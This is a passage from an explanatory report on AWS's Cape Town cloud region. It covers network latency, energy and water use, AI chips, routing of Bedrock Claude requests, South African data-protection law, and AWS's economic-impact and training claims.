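| Cairo | 7,240 km | 72 ms | 2,570 km | 26 ms |

When AWS opened its Africa (Cape Town) region in 2020, it was still planning its regions in Spain and Italy. Both have since opened, and Lagos is closer to Spain than to Cape Town. Cape Town is therefore no longer the obvious choice for a Nigerian company that cares only about speed, and it never was for an Egyptian one.

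Nairobi gets lower latency from Cape Town than from Europe, but AWS's region in Bahrain is closer still, at about 3,380 km or 34 milliseconds. A Kenyan company might have chosen Bahrain for that reason before March 2026. After the drone strikes, the extra seven milliseconds to Cape Town must seem a minor drawback.

Real delays are longer than these because cables follow coasts and roads, and equipment along the way adds time. If the route from Nairobi to Cape Town were 50% longer than the straight line, the round trip would take at least 62 milliseconds. The route also depends on which networks a customer's internet provider has agreements with, so two customers on the same street can have different delays. A company can use straight-line distances to decide which regions to test, but it should measure the delay from its own offices before choosing one.

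Delays of a few dozen milliseconds can add up because one click can require several round trips. To open a secure web page, a browser usually needs one to connect to the server, one to agree on encryption and one to fetch the page. Those three trips take at least 123 milliseconds from Nairobi to Cape Town and 143 from Lagos. Most people would barely notice a single delay of that length, but they would notice if the page then made ten more requests, each sent only after the previous one had finished.

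AWS advertises delays of under 10 milliseconds for people near a Local Zone, so the same three trips within Lagos would take less than 30 milliseconds. Johannesburg is in the same country as AWS's Cape Town region but 1,260 km away, so a round trip takes at least 13 milliseconds. A share-trading firm or an online game there would benefit from the Local Zone that AWS planned in 2022.

For payroll software or an online shop, Cape Town is fast enough for most of sub-Saharan Africa. Outside southern Africa, though, it is little or no faster than Europe, and the better reasons to use it are legal or political. A Nigerian or Kenyan company may want to keep its data in Africa, but a law requiring data to stay in Nigeria or Kenya would rule out Cape Town as well as Spain.

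### Electricity

Data centres need electricity to run their computers and more to cool them. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity went into computing.

AWS reports an average PUE for Cape Town of 1.24 in both 2023 and 2024, and 1.19 in 2025. For every 100 units of energy the computers used, cooling and other overheads used 24 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, so the total energy needed for the same amount of computing fell by about 4%. Cutting overheads further can save at most the remaining 19 units.

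PUE does not measure how much electricity AWS uses. If its computers in Cape Town used 5% more energy in 2025 than in 2024, total consumption there would have risen slightly despite the better ratio. AWS is expanding heavily there, so growth of more than 5% seems likely. The published averages also leave out any data centres that another company runs for AWS.

The fact sheet also cites a study that AWS released with the consultancy Accenture, which estimates that well-tuned work on AWS is up to 4.1 times as efficient as the same work in a company's own data centre. Better cooling can explain only part of that. Even a wasteful company data centre with a PUE of 2.0 would use only 1.7 times as much energy as AWS's Cape Town data centres for the same computing. The rest would have to come from newer chips and busier servers, which is plausible because many companies own servers that sit idle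 for much of the day. But the estimate is a best case, and AWS helped to produce it.

### Water

AWS withdrew 9,506,756 litres of water in Cape Town in 2025, or about 26,000 litres a day. During the 2018 drought, when the city feared its taps would run dry, it asked residents to use no more than 50 litres a day each. At that rate, AWS's water would have supplied about 520 people, in a city of more than four million. This is a small amount for three zones of data centres, and water use does not seem to be a strong objection to AWS's Cape Town region at its present size.

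Withdrawal means the water AWS takes in, some of which may later go to the sewers. It excludes the water that power stations use to generate AWS's electricity. AWS also promises to return more water to communities than it uses by 2030 and says it is 75% of the way there, but the goal is company-wide, so the 75% figure doesn't measure progress in Cape Town.

For 2023, 2024 and 2025, the fact sheet gives only dashes for water usage effectiveness, the litres of water a data centre uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers consume. AWS may have had a harmless reason for leaving out the figures, but without them outsiders can't use the region's water use to make a rough estimate of its electricity use. At 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, an invented figure, 9.5 million litres would imply about 95 million kilowatt-hours a year for the computers alone.

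### Solar power and the national grid

Amazon buys power from a solar plant in South Africa's Northern Cape, its first in the country. The plant has a capacity of 10 megawatts (MW), its output in strong sun. It generates about 28,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, an average of 3.2 MW. This is about a third of capacity because the plant produces nothing at night and less under cloud.

The plant feeds the public grid, and Amazon counts its output against the electricity Amazon's buildings use. Suppose a data centre draws a steady 3.2 MW. Over a year it uses the same 28,000 MWh that the plant produces, so its owner could say that it matches all its electricity with solar power. At noon in summer the plant produces up to 6.8 MW more than the data centre needs, and other customers use the surplus. The plant produces nothing at midnight, so the data centre then runs entirely on the grid's other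 sources.

South Africa generates most of its electricity from coal. AWS estimates that the solar plant avoids 25,000 tons of carbon emissions a year, or about 0.9 tons per MWh. The figure is that high because the solar power mainly replaces coal, so the plant probably reduces emissions by more than it would in a country with cleaner electricity. But it can't power the Cape Town servers after dark. For that, Amazon would need batteries, or a mix of wind and other sources that could supply power all night.

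Amazon has invested in other solar and wind projects in South Africa, but AWS does not give their size in the fact sheet. It gives only a worldwide total of more than 700 projects with over 40 gigawatts of capacity, about 4,000 times that of the Northern Cape plant.

South Africa's grid has become more reliable. Load shedding was at its worst in 2023, when South Africans had power cuts on most days of the year. It became much rarer from the spring of 2024, and Eskom, the state-owned power company, entered 2026 after more than seven months without any. AWS benefits too, because although its back-up generators can keep the zones running through a power cut, generators usually burn diesel, which is expensive and polluting. AWS does not disclose how much fuel it burned in Cape Town in the years when power cuts were frequent.

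It also doesn't give the Cape Town region's total electricity use, or the most power it can draw at once. Without the total, outsiders can't tell whether 28,000 MWh of solar power covers most of the region's needs or only a small part. Peak demand would also be a better guide to the 2023 pledge than the rand figures, because a data centre's size in megawatts shows how much computing it can hold, regardless of equipment costs or exchange rates.

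## How AI models are run from Cape Town

A company can use AI through AWS's Cape Town region in two ways. It can rent a server with suitable chips and install its own model, in which case all the processing happens in South Africa. Or it can call a ready-made model through AWS's Bedrock service. Bedrock accepts the request in Cape Town, but Anthropic's Claude models almost certainly run in another country.

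The pledged R30.4 billion is for the costs of the Cape Town region, so it probably does not cover a computer in Sweden used to answer a South African bank's question.

### Training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that combines them with what the user types in. Training is how the developer finds good values for the parameters. The developer runs huge amounts of text through the model, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the model's predictions. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips and several weeks or months. The chips exchange results constantly, so they have to be close together on a very fast network.

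Inference is running the finished model to get an answer, without changing its parameters. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses its parameters again for each token. This takes far less computing than training, but the chips need enough memory to hold the parameters. In a common compressed format, each parameter takes up one byte, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 8 gigabytes (GB) and one with a trillion needs 1,000 GB, plus some working space.

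Few companies anywhere train a large model from scratch. What the customers in Ball's speech need from day to day is inference.

### The chips in Cape Town

An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU), built for the calculations that AI models need. AWS brought its G4 servers, which use NVIDIA's T4 chip, to Cape Town in August 2020, four months after the region opened (AWS, 2020). It recommended them for inference, which means running trained models, in tasks such as recognising speech, classifying images and translating. Holori's price page *inf1.xlarge* also listed the Inf1 server in Cape Town in January 2026. Inf1 uses Inferentia, a chip that AWS designed for inference. Both server types date from 2019.

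AWS sells several newer types elsewhere.

| Server type | Accelerator | Memory per chip | In Cape Town? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G4dn | NVIDIA T4 | 16 GB | Yes, since August 2020 |
| Inf1 | AWS Inferentia | 8 GB | Yes |
| G5 | NVIDIA A10G | 24 GB | Apparently not |
| G6 | NVIDIA L4 | 24 GB | Apparently not |
| G7e | NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | Apparently not |
| P6-B300 | NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | about 260 GB | Apparently not |

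The "apparently not" entries are based on AWS's launch announcements, so they could miss a later addition. AWS's *Amazon EC2 G5 instances now available in additional regions* (2023) listed six more regions for the G5, which runs models up to three times as fast as the G4dn. AWS's *Amazon EC2 G6 instances now available in additional regions* (2024) listed five for the G6. Both lists included São Paulo but not Cape Town.

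AWS has been adding other hardware in Cape Town. In February 2026 alone, it introduced several new server types there, all with ordinary processors, according to its *Relevant News for Cape Town*. These servers can still run some AI. AWS advertises one of them, the M8i, as up to 40% faster than its predecessor at running the models that online shops use to recommend products.

The P6-B300, the top server in AWS's range, has eight accelerators and 2.1 TB of accelerator memory, about as much as 130 T4 chips. AWS sells it for training and running models with trillions of parameters, and extended it to Hyderabad and São Paulo in August 2026 (AWS, 2026). A full G7e server, used for inference, has 768 GB of accelerator memory, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 G7e instances are now generally available* (2026).

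Cloud companies usually attribute the lack of such hardware in Africa to low demand, power and cooling needs, and complicated regulation, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026). São Paulo also has to deal with power, cooling and regulation, but it has the P6-B300. Low demand therefore seems the most likely reason for Cape Town's older chips, though AWS has not said so.

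Servers with AI accelerators also cost more in Cape Town. Holori lists the smallest Inf1 server there at $0.302 an hour. The same server in Northern Virginia has for years been listed at $0.228. The Cape Town price is 32% higher, while ordinary servers there cost about 20% more than in the cheapest region. A customer in Cape Town who commits to three years pays as little as $0.145 an hour, so a company with steady work can save more by committing than by moving to Virginia and paying by the hour.

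### Bedrock comes to Cape Town

Companies that rent an accelerator have to install and maintain the model themselves, and they pay for the server even when it is idle. The smallest T4 server costs about $384 a month in Northern Virginia when running continuously, according to Holori's *AWS g4dn.xlarge Price*. On Bedrock's standard terms, customers pay for the tokens they use and AWS manages the servers.

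AWS opened Bedrock in Cape Town on 19 November 2025, at the same time as in Calgary, Mexico and Bahrain. AWS promised "a variety of foundation models" in its announcement, *Amazon Bedrock is now available in additional Regions* (2025), but did not name any.

The Claude models followed in early 2026 through global cross-Region inference, which accepts a request in one region and may process it in another. AWS had introduced the feature on 3 September 2025 for only one model, Claude Sonnet 4 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4*, 2025). In Cape Town it started with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (AWS, *Scale AI in South Africa using Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference*).

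The choice of models has grown since then. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists ten that customers can reach through global routing, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Cape Town is among the regions that accept requests for them. A developer there can therefore use much the same Claude models as one in Virginia. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but T4 chips from 2018 would almost certainly be too small and slow to run them well. South African customers might still not have access to these models if AWS had waited until it had suitable chips in Cape Town.

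### One request, step by step

Suppose a bank in Cape Town wants Claude to read a customer's payslip and find the monthly income.

1. The bank's program sends the payslip and its question to Bedrock's address in Cape Town. The model name it uses starts with "global", which allows Bedrock to use any supported region.
2. Bedrock checks that the bank has three permissions: one for the global service in Cape Town, one for the model as listed in Cape Town and one for the model worldwide. If any is missing, it refuses the request.
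3. Bedrock picks a region with free capacity. The bank cannot choose which.
4. The payslip travels to that region, encrypted, over AWS's own network.
5. Accelerators there run the model and produce an answer.
6. The answer returns, also encrypted, to the bank's program in Cape Town.
7. AWS's logging service records the request in Cape Town.

Sending a request abroad adds a delay, but it is short compared with the many seconds a long answer can take to generate. Global routing makes the service more dependable, because Bedrock can use another region when one is busy or damaged.

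AWS limits how many tokens each customer can use per minute. For Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, each token of the answer counts as five. A payslip and question totaling 3,000 tokens, with an answer of 500, would use 5,500 tokens of the bank's allowance. Shorter answers therefore let the bank process more documents per minute.

A developer could easily miss that the payslip goes abroad. The sample program that AWS published for South African customers sets the region to Cape Town, and the only sign that requests go elsewhere is the word "global" in the model's name and in a comment. The log has a field for the region where each request ran. A sample entry in AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference* shows a request from Sydney that ran in Melbourne. The bank could use that field to count how many payslips went to each region, but only after they had been sent.

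Large organisations often block every AWS region except a few approved ones. Global requests carry the region name "unspecified", so a bank that has approved only Cape Town will block them unless it makes an exception. This is a useful safeguard because developers who get the error message have to ask permission from someone responsible for the bank's data.

### What runs inside South Africa

AWS's documentation gives three options for where a model runs. "In-Region" keeps a request in one region, "geographic" keeps it within an area such as the European Union, and "global" allows it to run in any supported region. AWS's *Claude Opus 5* page lists only the global option as available for Cape Town. Anthropic also lists Cape Town as global only for all the Claude models it offers there.

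The "no" for in-Region means that AWS doesn't offer a guarantee that the request will stay in Cape Town, but the region could still have machines able to run Claude. Northern Virginia has the same "no" on Bedrock's main service, although it handles many American requests. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, global requests can go to any commercial region, including Cape Town, so a request from Cape Town could in principle run there. The age of the region's known chips makes this unlikely, and a customer who needs local processing can't ask for it.

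It is less clear whether Bedrock runs any other company's models in Cape Town. AWS publishes this information separately for each model and does not seem to have announced a model that runs entirely within South Africa.

A customer can be certain only if it runs its own copy of a model on a server it rents in Cape Town. Many good models are free to download. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on a single T4 in the one-byte format, with room left for the payslip. A model of that size should be able to pick out an income figure or sort letters by subject. It would do worse than Claude on long or difficult work, and the bank would need staff to keep the system running.

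Some people have wrongly assumed that using Bedrock in Cape Town keeps AI processing in South Africa. An unsigned memo, *SA LLM residency* (2026), corrected a web page that had recommended Bedrock for this purpose. The memo is a weak source on the law, but it is right about Claude, and its explanation matches AWS's own. According to the memo, Microsoft can keep some OpenAI models in Johannesburg, but only for customers who reserve capacity.

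### Geographic profiles, and why Africa has none

Geographic routing limits a request to a group of regions in one part of the world, which is broader than a single region but narrower than global routing. For Claude Opus 5, AWS offers it in the United States (with Canadian customers included), the European Union, Australia and India. A request made in Ireland can stay there or go to Frankfurt, Stockholm, Milan, Spain or Paris, but it can't leave the EU. A request made in Mumbai can stay there or go to Hyderabad.

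AWS offers the same for some OpenAI models in India, according to eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India*. eWeek pointed out that local processing alone does not make a company compliant with Indian law, and that the company still has to handle the data properly in every other respect.

None of these areas is in Africa. A geographic profile needs at least two regions to split requests between, and AWS has only one on the continent. The nearest equivalent would be an in-Region service in Cape Town, like the one AWS offers for Opus 5 in Seoul. To provide it, AWS would have to install enough modern accelerators in Cape Town to handle peak demand without sending requests abroad. Customers would probably pay more, since Anthropic lists a 10% premium for requests that must stay in one region.

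Cape Town shares this gap with some much richer places. In AWS's list for Opus 5, 14 of the 35 regions, including Tokyo and Singapore, have only global routing. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* lists only global and American routing for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, so a German company can't keep that model's processing in Europe either.

AWS recommends geographic routing for customers who must control where their data goes, and global routing for those who don't. Of the two, only global routing is available in Cape Town, so customers there who need that control can't use the option AWS recommends for them.

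### South African law on sending data abroad

Section 72 of POPIA, South Africa's data protection law, restricts transfers of personal information to a third party in another country. An organisation needs at least one of these grounds:

- The recipient is bound by a law, a contract or a corporate group's rules that protect the data about as well as POPIA does, including if it passes the data on to another country.
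- The person consents.
- The transfer is necessary for a contract with the person, or for steps the person asked for before signing one.
- The transfer is necessary for a contract with someone else that is in the person's interest.
- The transfer benefits the person, who would probably agree but whom the organisation can't practicably ask.

POPIA does not require personal data to stay in South Africa. Because it uses a separate term, "operator", for a company that processes data for another, as AWS does, lawyers can argue over whether an operator is a "third party" under section 72, though a careful bank would assume that it is.

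The National Policy on Data and Cloud, which the government published in May 2024, leaves POPIA to govern most cross-border data transfers, but requires data that concerns national security and sovereignty to be stored only in South Africa. A 2021 draft went further and would have required data classed as critical information infrastructure to be both stored and processed in the country.

The change of wording matters because Bedrock's global routing can process data outside the country where it is stored. A defence department could keep its files in Cape Town, send their contents to a model abroad and argue that it had stored nothing outside the country. That would follow the policy's wording but defeat its purpose, and a security official seems very unlikely to approve it. The policy guides government departments and future laws, so it doesn't bind a private bank as POPIA does.

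### The bank and the payslip

A contract is the most practical ground for the bank. The bank already needs a written contract with AWS, because POPIA requires an operator to keep personal data secure. To satisfy section 72, the contract must cover every country where Bedrock might run the model. It must also cover the bank's business customers, because POPIA protects companies as well as people. European privacy law protects only people, so a contract written for it may not be enough.

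Consent is harder to rely on. Under POPIA it has to be voluntary, specific and informed, and the customer can withdraw it. The bank could not say which country would receive the payslip, because Bedrock selects the country only when the request arrives. The same problem affects the notice that section 18 requires the bank to give customers when it collects their data, because the notice has to mention a planned transfer abroad and the level of protection in the country concerned.

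The bank might also argue that the transfer is necessary for the loan the customer wants. This argument seems weak, because an employee could read the payslip in Cape Town, as bank employees did for decades.

South African payslips often show union fees, which can reveal trade union membership. POPIA treats that membership as special personal information, along with health, religion and race. A bank that wants to send such data to a country without adequate data protection must first get authorisation from the Information Regulator. With global routing, the bank can't rule out that the data will go to such a country.

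Banks must also follow a 2018 directive from their supervisor, the Prudential Authority, on cloud computing and moving data offshore. It allows both, provided the bank manages the risks and the Authority can still access the data.

The bank's software could delete the customer's name, identity number and union fees in Cape Town before sending the rest. The remaining text might still count as personal information if the bank can match it to the customer, but much less harm could result if something went wrong.

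The bank could also send its requests from Cape Town to AWS's region in Ireland and use European routing. The payslip would still leave South Africa, but the bank would know which six regions might process it, all in countries with strong privacy laws. It would probably pay the 10% premium, and its request logs would be in Ireland. For a bank that wants Claude and can lawfully send data abroad, this looks better than the global service in Cape Town.

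If the payslip must not leave South Africa at all, the bank should run a smaller model on its own rented server. Reading an income figure is a simple task, so the smaller model may be almost as accurate.

### American access to the data

The bank also has to consider the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires an American cloud company to hand over data it possesses or controls, wherever the data is stored, if investigators present a valid legal order. Investigators normally need a judge's warrant for the contents of files or messages. Congress passed the law while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails it kept in Ireland.

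AWS is an American company, so the law applies to documents stored in Cape Town as much as to those in Virginia. Running Claude entirely within the Cape Town Region would not change that. Sending a payslip to Ireland or India for a few seconds adds little exposure to American law, but it does put the data within reach of Irish or Indian authorities.

American providers can ask a court to cancel or narrow an order that conflicts with foreign law. The CLOUD Act has a special procedure for this, but only for countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. South Africa does not appear to have signed one, so AWS would have to rely on more general legal arguments on the bank's behalf. The risk matters more for a government ministry or a company in a dispute with the US government than for most bank customers, who will never interest American investigators.

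### AWS's answer on encryption and control

AWS's two main answers to these concerns are that it encrypts data moving between regions and lets customers decide whether to use global routing. A bank that uses global routing has made the choice that AWS promised customers in 2020, though its developers may not have noticed. In its post for South African customers, AWS tells them to check whether global routing meets their obligations under POPIA and explains two ways to block it. Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run Claude on Bedrock.

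Encryption protects the payslip from anyone who taps the cable, but the legal questions remain because the machine abroad has to decrypt the payslip before the model can process it. If the bank is only storing documents, it can encrypt them with keys that AWS doesn't hold, so that AWS can give investigators only unreadable files.

AWS's statements about storing data abroad are not entirely consistent. AWS says in its security post that it stores no customer data in the region where the model runs, but it warns in its documentation that it may keep prompts and answers in some of those regions to detect abuse. The warning covers opt-in regions, which customers normally have to switch on before using them, but Bedrock can send requests there even if the customer has not switched them on.

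The documentation may be out of date, because the same page still lists only one Claude model as available for global routing. But if the warning still applies, a copy of the payslip could remain in a country the bank did not choose, perhaps long after the customer gets the loan. The bank should ask AWS in writing which statement is correct, where it keeps such copies and for how long.

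## What AWS says South Africa gains in output, jobs and training

In an April 2023 economic impact study, AWS estimated that its Cape Town region, in which it is investing R46 billion, added R12 billion to South Africa's gross domestic product (GDP) between 2018 and 2022. It expected the region to add another R68 billion by 2029, for a total of R80 billion over twelve years. It also estimated that its spending supports an average of 5,700 full-time-equivalent jobs a year at local suppliers.

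AWS did the study itself. The Western Cape Government described it as "commissioned by AWS", which suggests an outside firm, but AWS presents it as its own work. According to Business Day, the study used Amazon's own projections and data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In a fact sheet on a similar study of eastern Oregon, AWS (2024) warned that no independent accounting firm had audited those figures. Outsiders can't repeat the South African calculation without Amazon's projections, but they can check whether its results are consistent with each other.

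### How the model works

AWS used an input-output model, a method for estimating how spending in one industry raises output in others. The economist Wassily Leontief won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for developing it. The model starts from a table of what each industry buys from the others. In its study of France, AWS (2022) gave the example that a dollar spent on construction might come with 20 cents spent on electricity and other utilities.

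Take an invented economy with only two industries. For each rand of output, they use the following:

| Per R1 of output | Construction | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from construction | – | R0.10 |
| Bought from utilities | R0.20 | – |
| Imports | R0.30 | R0.10 |
| Wages and profits | R0.50 | R0.80 |

Suppose AWS pays a construction company R98 million for a building. The company needs R19.6 million of electricity and water to do the work. To supply it, the utilities order R1.96 million of construction, such as repairs to a substation, and that takes a little more electricity. Each round is much smaller than the one before. Two equations give the total, in millions of rand:

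- construction output = 98 + 0.1 × utilities output
- utilities output = 0.2 × construction output

The solution is R100 million of construction and R20 million of utilities, so AWS's R98 million leads to R120 million of output.

Real tables have dozens of industries, and economists write all the equations at once as x = Ax + f, where f lists what AWS spends in each industry, x lists the resulting outputs, and A is the table of purchases between industries. Rearranging gives x = (I − A)⁻¹f, where I is the identity matrix, which works like the number 1, and the −1 means the matrix version of division.

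The R120 million counts the electricity twice, because the price of the building already includes it. GDP includes only value added, which is what remains of a firm's sales after it has paid its suppliers. In the example, value added is R50 million in construction and R16 million in utilities, or R66 million in total. Another R32 million pays for imports.

The R66 million and the R32 million add up to AWS's R98 million because, leaving taxes aside, every rand AWS spends becomes either income in South Africa or payment for an import. Purchases from suppliers therefore can't add more to GDP than AWS spends.

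Imported servers reduce the gain further. If AWS spends half of its R98 million on servers from abroad, the local builder receives R49 million. Output falls to R60 million and GDP to R33 million, so each rand AWS spends adds 34 cents to GDP instead of 67. Amazon also treats imported goods and services as having no effect on the local economy in its related model for solar and wind farms.

Workers also spend their wages, which AWS calls the induced effect. It calls its own spending the direct effect and the orders further down the supply chain the indirect effect. If R40 million of the R66 million is wages, workers spend 90% of it, and two thirds of that spending becomes income in South Africa, this adds R24 million. If later rounds follow the same pattern, the total comes to about R104 million, slightly more than AWS spent. If half of AWS's spending went on imported servers, the total would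 be R52 million.

### Why the forecast is so much higher

AWS's figures for 2018 to 2022 work out at 77 cents of GDP for each rand spent, which is within the range the model can produce. For 2023 to 2029 they work out at R2.24, more than twice the example's result even when it includes household spending and assumes no servers are imported. The effects on suppliers and their workers can't plausibly explain a figure that high.

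AWS's studies of Spain and France suggest the reason. The ratio is low in the Spanish study (AWS, 2021), as it is in the early South African study, and high in the French study.

| Study | AWS spending | Estimated GDP | GDP per rand or euro spent | Counts the value added by cloud services? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2018–2022 | R15.6 billion | R12 billion | 0.77 | Yes |
| South Africa, 2023–2029 | R30.4 billion | R68 billion | 2.24 | Yes |
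| Spain, ten years from 2021 | €2.5 billion | €1.8 billion | 0.72 | No |
| France, 2017–2031 | €6 billion | €16.8 billion | 2.80 | Yes |

In Spain, AWS estimated only the effect of building and running its data centres, while in France it also counted the value added by selling cloud services. According to Business Day, the South African estimate also includes value added in the information technology sector. This value was small at first, because AWS was already paying for buildings and servers but the Cape Town region had no customers until April 2020. The region should have much more to sell by the forecast years.

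By a rough calculation, if each rand AWS spends from 2023 to 2029 added 77 cents to GDP, as in the earlier period, the R30.4 billion would add about R23 billion. The other R45 billion would have to come mainly from growing cloud sales. More than half of the R80 billion is therefore probably AWS's own business, rather than the wider effect suggested by the title of its blog post on the study, "AWS investment in South Africa results in economic ripple effect".

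This makes the forecast more believable in one respect. AWS expects to make a profit on what it spends in Cape Town, so its sales over the years should exceed its costs. The R80 billion depends on finding enough customers, not on an unusual multiplier. But it also means the figure is largely a sales forecast, which AWS made in 2023.

South Africans will not receive all of this value added. If a customer pays AWS R100 and AWS spends R30 of it on electricity, security and repairs, the other R70 counts towards GDP. Part of the R70 is wages for local staff. Much of the rest pays for imported servers to replace worn-out ones, or goes to Amazon in Seattle as profit. That profit still counts towards South Africa's GDP because GDP measures production within a country's borders, whoever owns the business.

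South Africa's official statistics may also show less than R80 billion. In the French study, AWS said its figures come from Amazon's internal management accounts and may differ from the accounts it files in France. Companies that sell across borders have some choice about where they record their revenue. AWS has not published its revenue from the Cape Town region.

### R80 billion in a R7 trillion economy

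AWS's R80 billion total covers twelve years, an average of R6.7 billion a year. That is about 0.1% of South Africa's 2023 GDP, which was about R7 trillion. For the forecast years alone, the average is R9.7 billion a year, or about 0.14% of 2023 GDP.

This is a sizeable contribution for one company. A comparable study, commissioned by South African Airways from Oxford Economics, estimated that the airline group contributed R9.1 billion to GDP in 2023/24 and supported 25,200 jobs. AWS expects to add about as much to GDP each year with less than a quarter of the jobs, as one would expect of a business that consists mostly of machines.

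### Jobs supported and jobs created

The model uses fixed ratios to convert output into jobs. If construction employs two people for every R1 million of output and utilities employ one for every R2 million, the R120 million in the example supports 210 jobs for a year. Part-time jobs count as fractions, so AWS counts jobs in full-time equivalents.

AWS wrote that its spending "supports" 5,700 jobs, but its manager Amrote Abdella told Business Day that "we've created about 5,700 jobs", and Hypertext also reported them as jobs created. A job is created only if it would not have existed without AWS, and the input-output model behind the figure cannot show that. If an electrician who would have had work anyway leaves a shopping-centre project to wire a data centre, the model still counts a supported job.

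AWS has also given two different periods for the 5,700. It gave the figure as the annual average for 2018 to 2022 in its blog post, but gave "more than 5 700" as the average for 2018 to 2029 in the press release that ITWeb published. The total would be 28,500 years of full-time work over the shorter period and 68,400 over the longer one. The longer period seems more likely, because AWS's French study also has a single average for the whole plan. If so, much of the work that Abdella described in April 2023 as already created was a forecast.

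These jobs are all at other companies, in telecommunications, construction, electricity generation, maintenance and data-centre operations. The figure excludes AWS's own employees. About 17 million people work in South Africa, so 5,700 jobs are about one in every 3,000 in the country. Keoikantse Marungwana, an analyst at the International Data Corporation, told Business Day that each job typically sustains three to five people in a South African household. At that rate, 5,700 jobs would sustain 17,000 to 28,500 people, though only newly created jobs would make them better off.

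AWS's other studies suggest that the job estimates are sensitive to the model's inputs. In France, AWS estimates that its plan supports one job for about every €76,000 it spends in a year. In Spain the figure is about €238,000, even though the Spanish count includes AWS's own staff and the French count does not. Wages in the two countries differ far too little to explain a threefold gap. AWS probably assumed very different shares of local spending or a different mix of suppliers, and it has not published those assumptions for South Africa either.

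### Fixed prices and spare capacity

An input-output model assumes that every industry can produce more at the same price and with the same mix of inputs. If AWS orders twice as many buildings, the model doubles the builders, cement and electricity required, without reducing the supply available to anyone else.

South Africa's electricity supply did not work that way for much of the period, because Eskom could not generate enough for its existing customers during load shedding. Any grid power a new data centre used at those times left less for other customers, and the model does not subtract their losses. The same flaw applies to specialised engineers, who are scarce in South Africa. AWS may have to outbid other employers for them, which would raise wages but add fewer jobs than the model predicts.

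The model also leaves out what would have happened without AWS. Some AWS customers would have rented servers from Microsoft or a South African hosting company, or bought their own. The R80 billion includes the sales AWS gained from these customers but doesn't subtract the sales other suppliers lost.

AWS can defend its method. Input-output analysis is standard in regional economics, and the OECD tables come from official statistics. Most of the money is also foreign. If the South African government built a stadium, taxpayers would otherwise have spent that money in the country, whereas Amazon would probably have spent its R46 billion elsewhere. And about a third of South Africa's workforce is unemployed, so many security guards, cleaners and building workers at AWS's suppliers would probably have had no other job. The assumption of spare capacity is more realistic for them than in a country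 with full employment.

For these reasons, the supplier part of the estimate is a reasonable upper limit. The cloud sales are a weaker part of the R80 billion, because high unemployment does not offset the business that local competitors lose to AWS.

### What customers gain

AWS also argues that its estimates are too low because they leave out the main benefit, which is the value customers get from cloud technology. For example, a bank that can test a new app in a week instead of a year may gain far more than it pays AWS. In its Spanish study, AWS called this customer value its key contribution to the economy but said it had no reliable estimates of it yet.

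AWS later commissioned the consultancy Telecom Advisory Services to estimate that benefit for South Africa. The consultancy estimated that cloud computing added R14.3 billion to the economy in 2021 (TechCentral, 2023). According to Hypertext, 78% of this (roughly R11.2 billion) came from higher productivity and 22% (roughly R3.1 billion) from spending on cloud services. The estimate covers all cloud companies, not just AWS.

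The productivity estimate relies on the consultants' statistical finding that GDP rises by 0.06% for every 1% increase in cloud use. But companies also buy more cloud services when business is good, so growth may cause some of the increase in cloud use. The report's headline figure, that wider adoption could be worth up to R3.9 trillion over ten years, needs even more caution because it averages R390 billion a year, 27 times the 2021 estimate.

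AWS treats productivity as a separate benefit. In a report on the United Arab Emirates, which Zawya covered, it distinguished the "productivity" effect of using the cloud from the "construction" effect of building and operating it. Adding the R14.3 billion to the figures in the South African impact study would count some cloud spending twice, because both include it.

To meet AWS's sales forecast, its cloud services would have to add R45 billion in value over seven years, or about R6.4 billion a year on average. That is twice the estimated value added by spending on all cloud services in 2021. The forecast is ambitious but possible, because the market has grown quickly and AWS also sells services from its Cape Town region to customers elsewhere in Africa.

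### What "trained" means

At the Johannesburg summit, AWS said it had trained more than one million Africans in cloud and AI skills. More than 350,000 of them are probably South Africans, since AWS's 2026 fact sheet gives that number for people trained in the country since 2017. That is a large share for a country with about 4% of Africa's population. In 2023, when it opened its training centre in Cape Town, Amazon put the South African total at just over 100,000.

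AWS says only that the 350,000 figure includes "free and paid training". It gives no minimum length and does not say whether people have to finish a course or pass a test. Cloud Practitioner Essentials, an online introduction for beginners, takes six hours, while the re/Start course takes twelve weeks of full-time study. If both count as training, a person who takes either course counts the same. AWS also doesn't say whether someone who takes two courses counts once or twice.

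The Cape Town Skills Centre, which officially opened in August 2023, was the company's first outside the United States. ITWeb reported that its free courses run from entry-level IT skills to advanced cloud computing. People elsewhere in the country can join the classes live online. According to AWS, learners can prepare there for its basic certificate, Certified Cloud Practitioner. They can also get career coaching and meet local employers.

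By September 2024 the centre had trained over 20,000 people, according to *AWS Skills Centre connects SA students with cloud training* (Malinga, 2024). That averages more than 70 new people every working day since the official opening, so most must have taken short courses. Some were probably schoolchildren, since a city official visiting the centre that year met high-school pupils at a workshop.

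Re/Start is more likely to change someone's career. AWS offers it free to people who are unemployed or underemployed, and they need no technical experience. Local organisations teach the course. One of them, Praesignis (2026), says more than 1,000 young people have taken part in its re/Start courses over the years. It also offers the course as part of a 12-month learnership, a South African form of training that combines study with work. Even if all the organisations together had several thousand graduates, that would be only about 1% of the 350,000.

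AWS has not published how many of the 350,000 found work or earned more because of their training. It has given results for some much smaller groups:

- Malinga reported that 90% of the first group trained at the Skills Centre with the bank Absa and Women in Tech found jobs, but gave no number of people.
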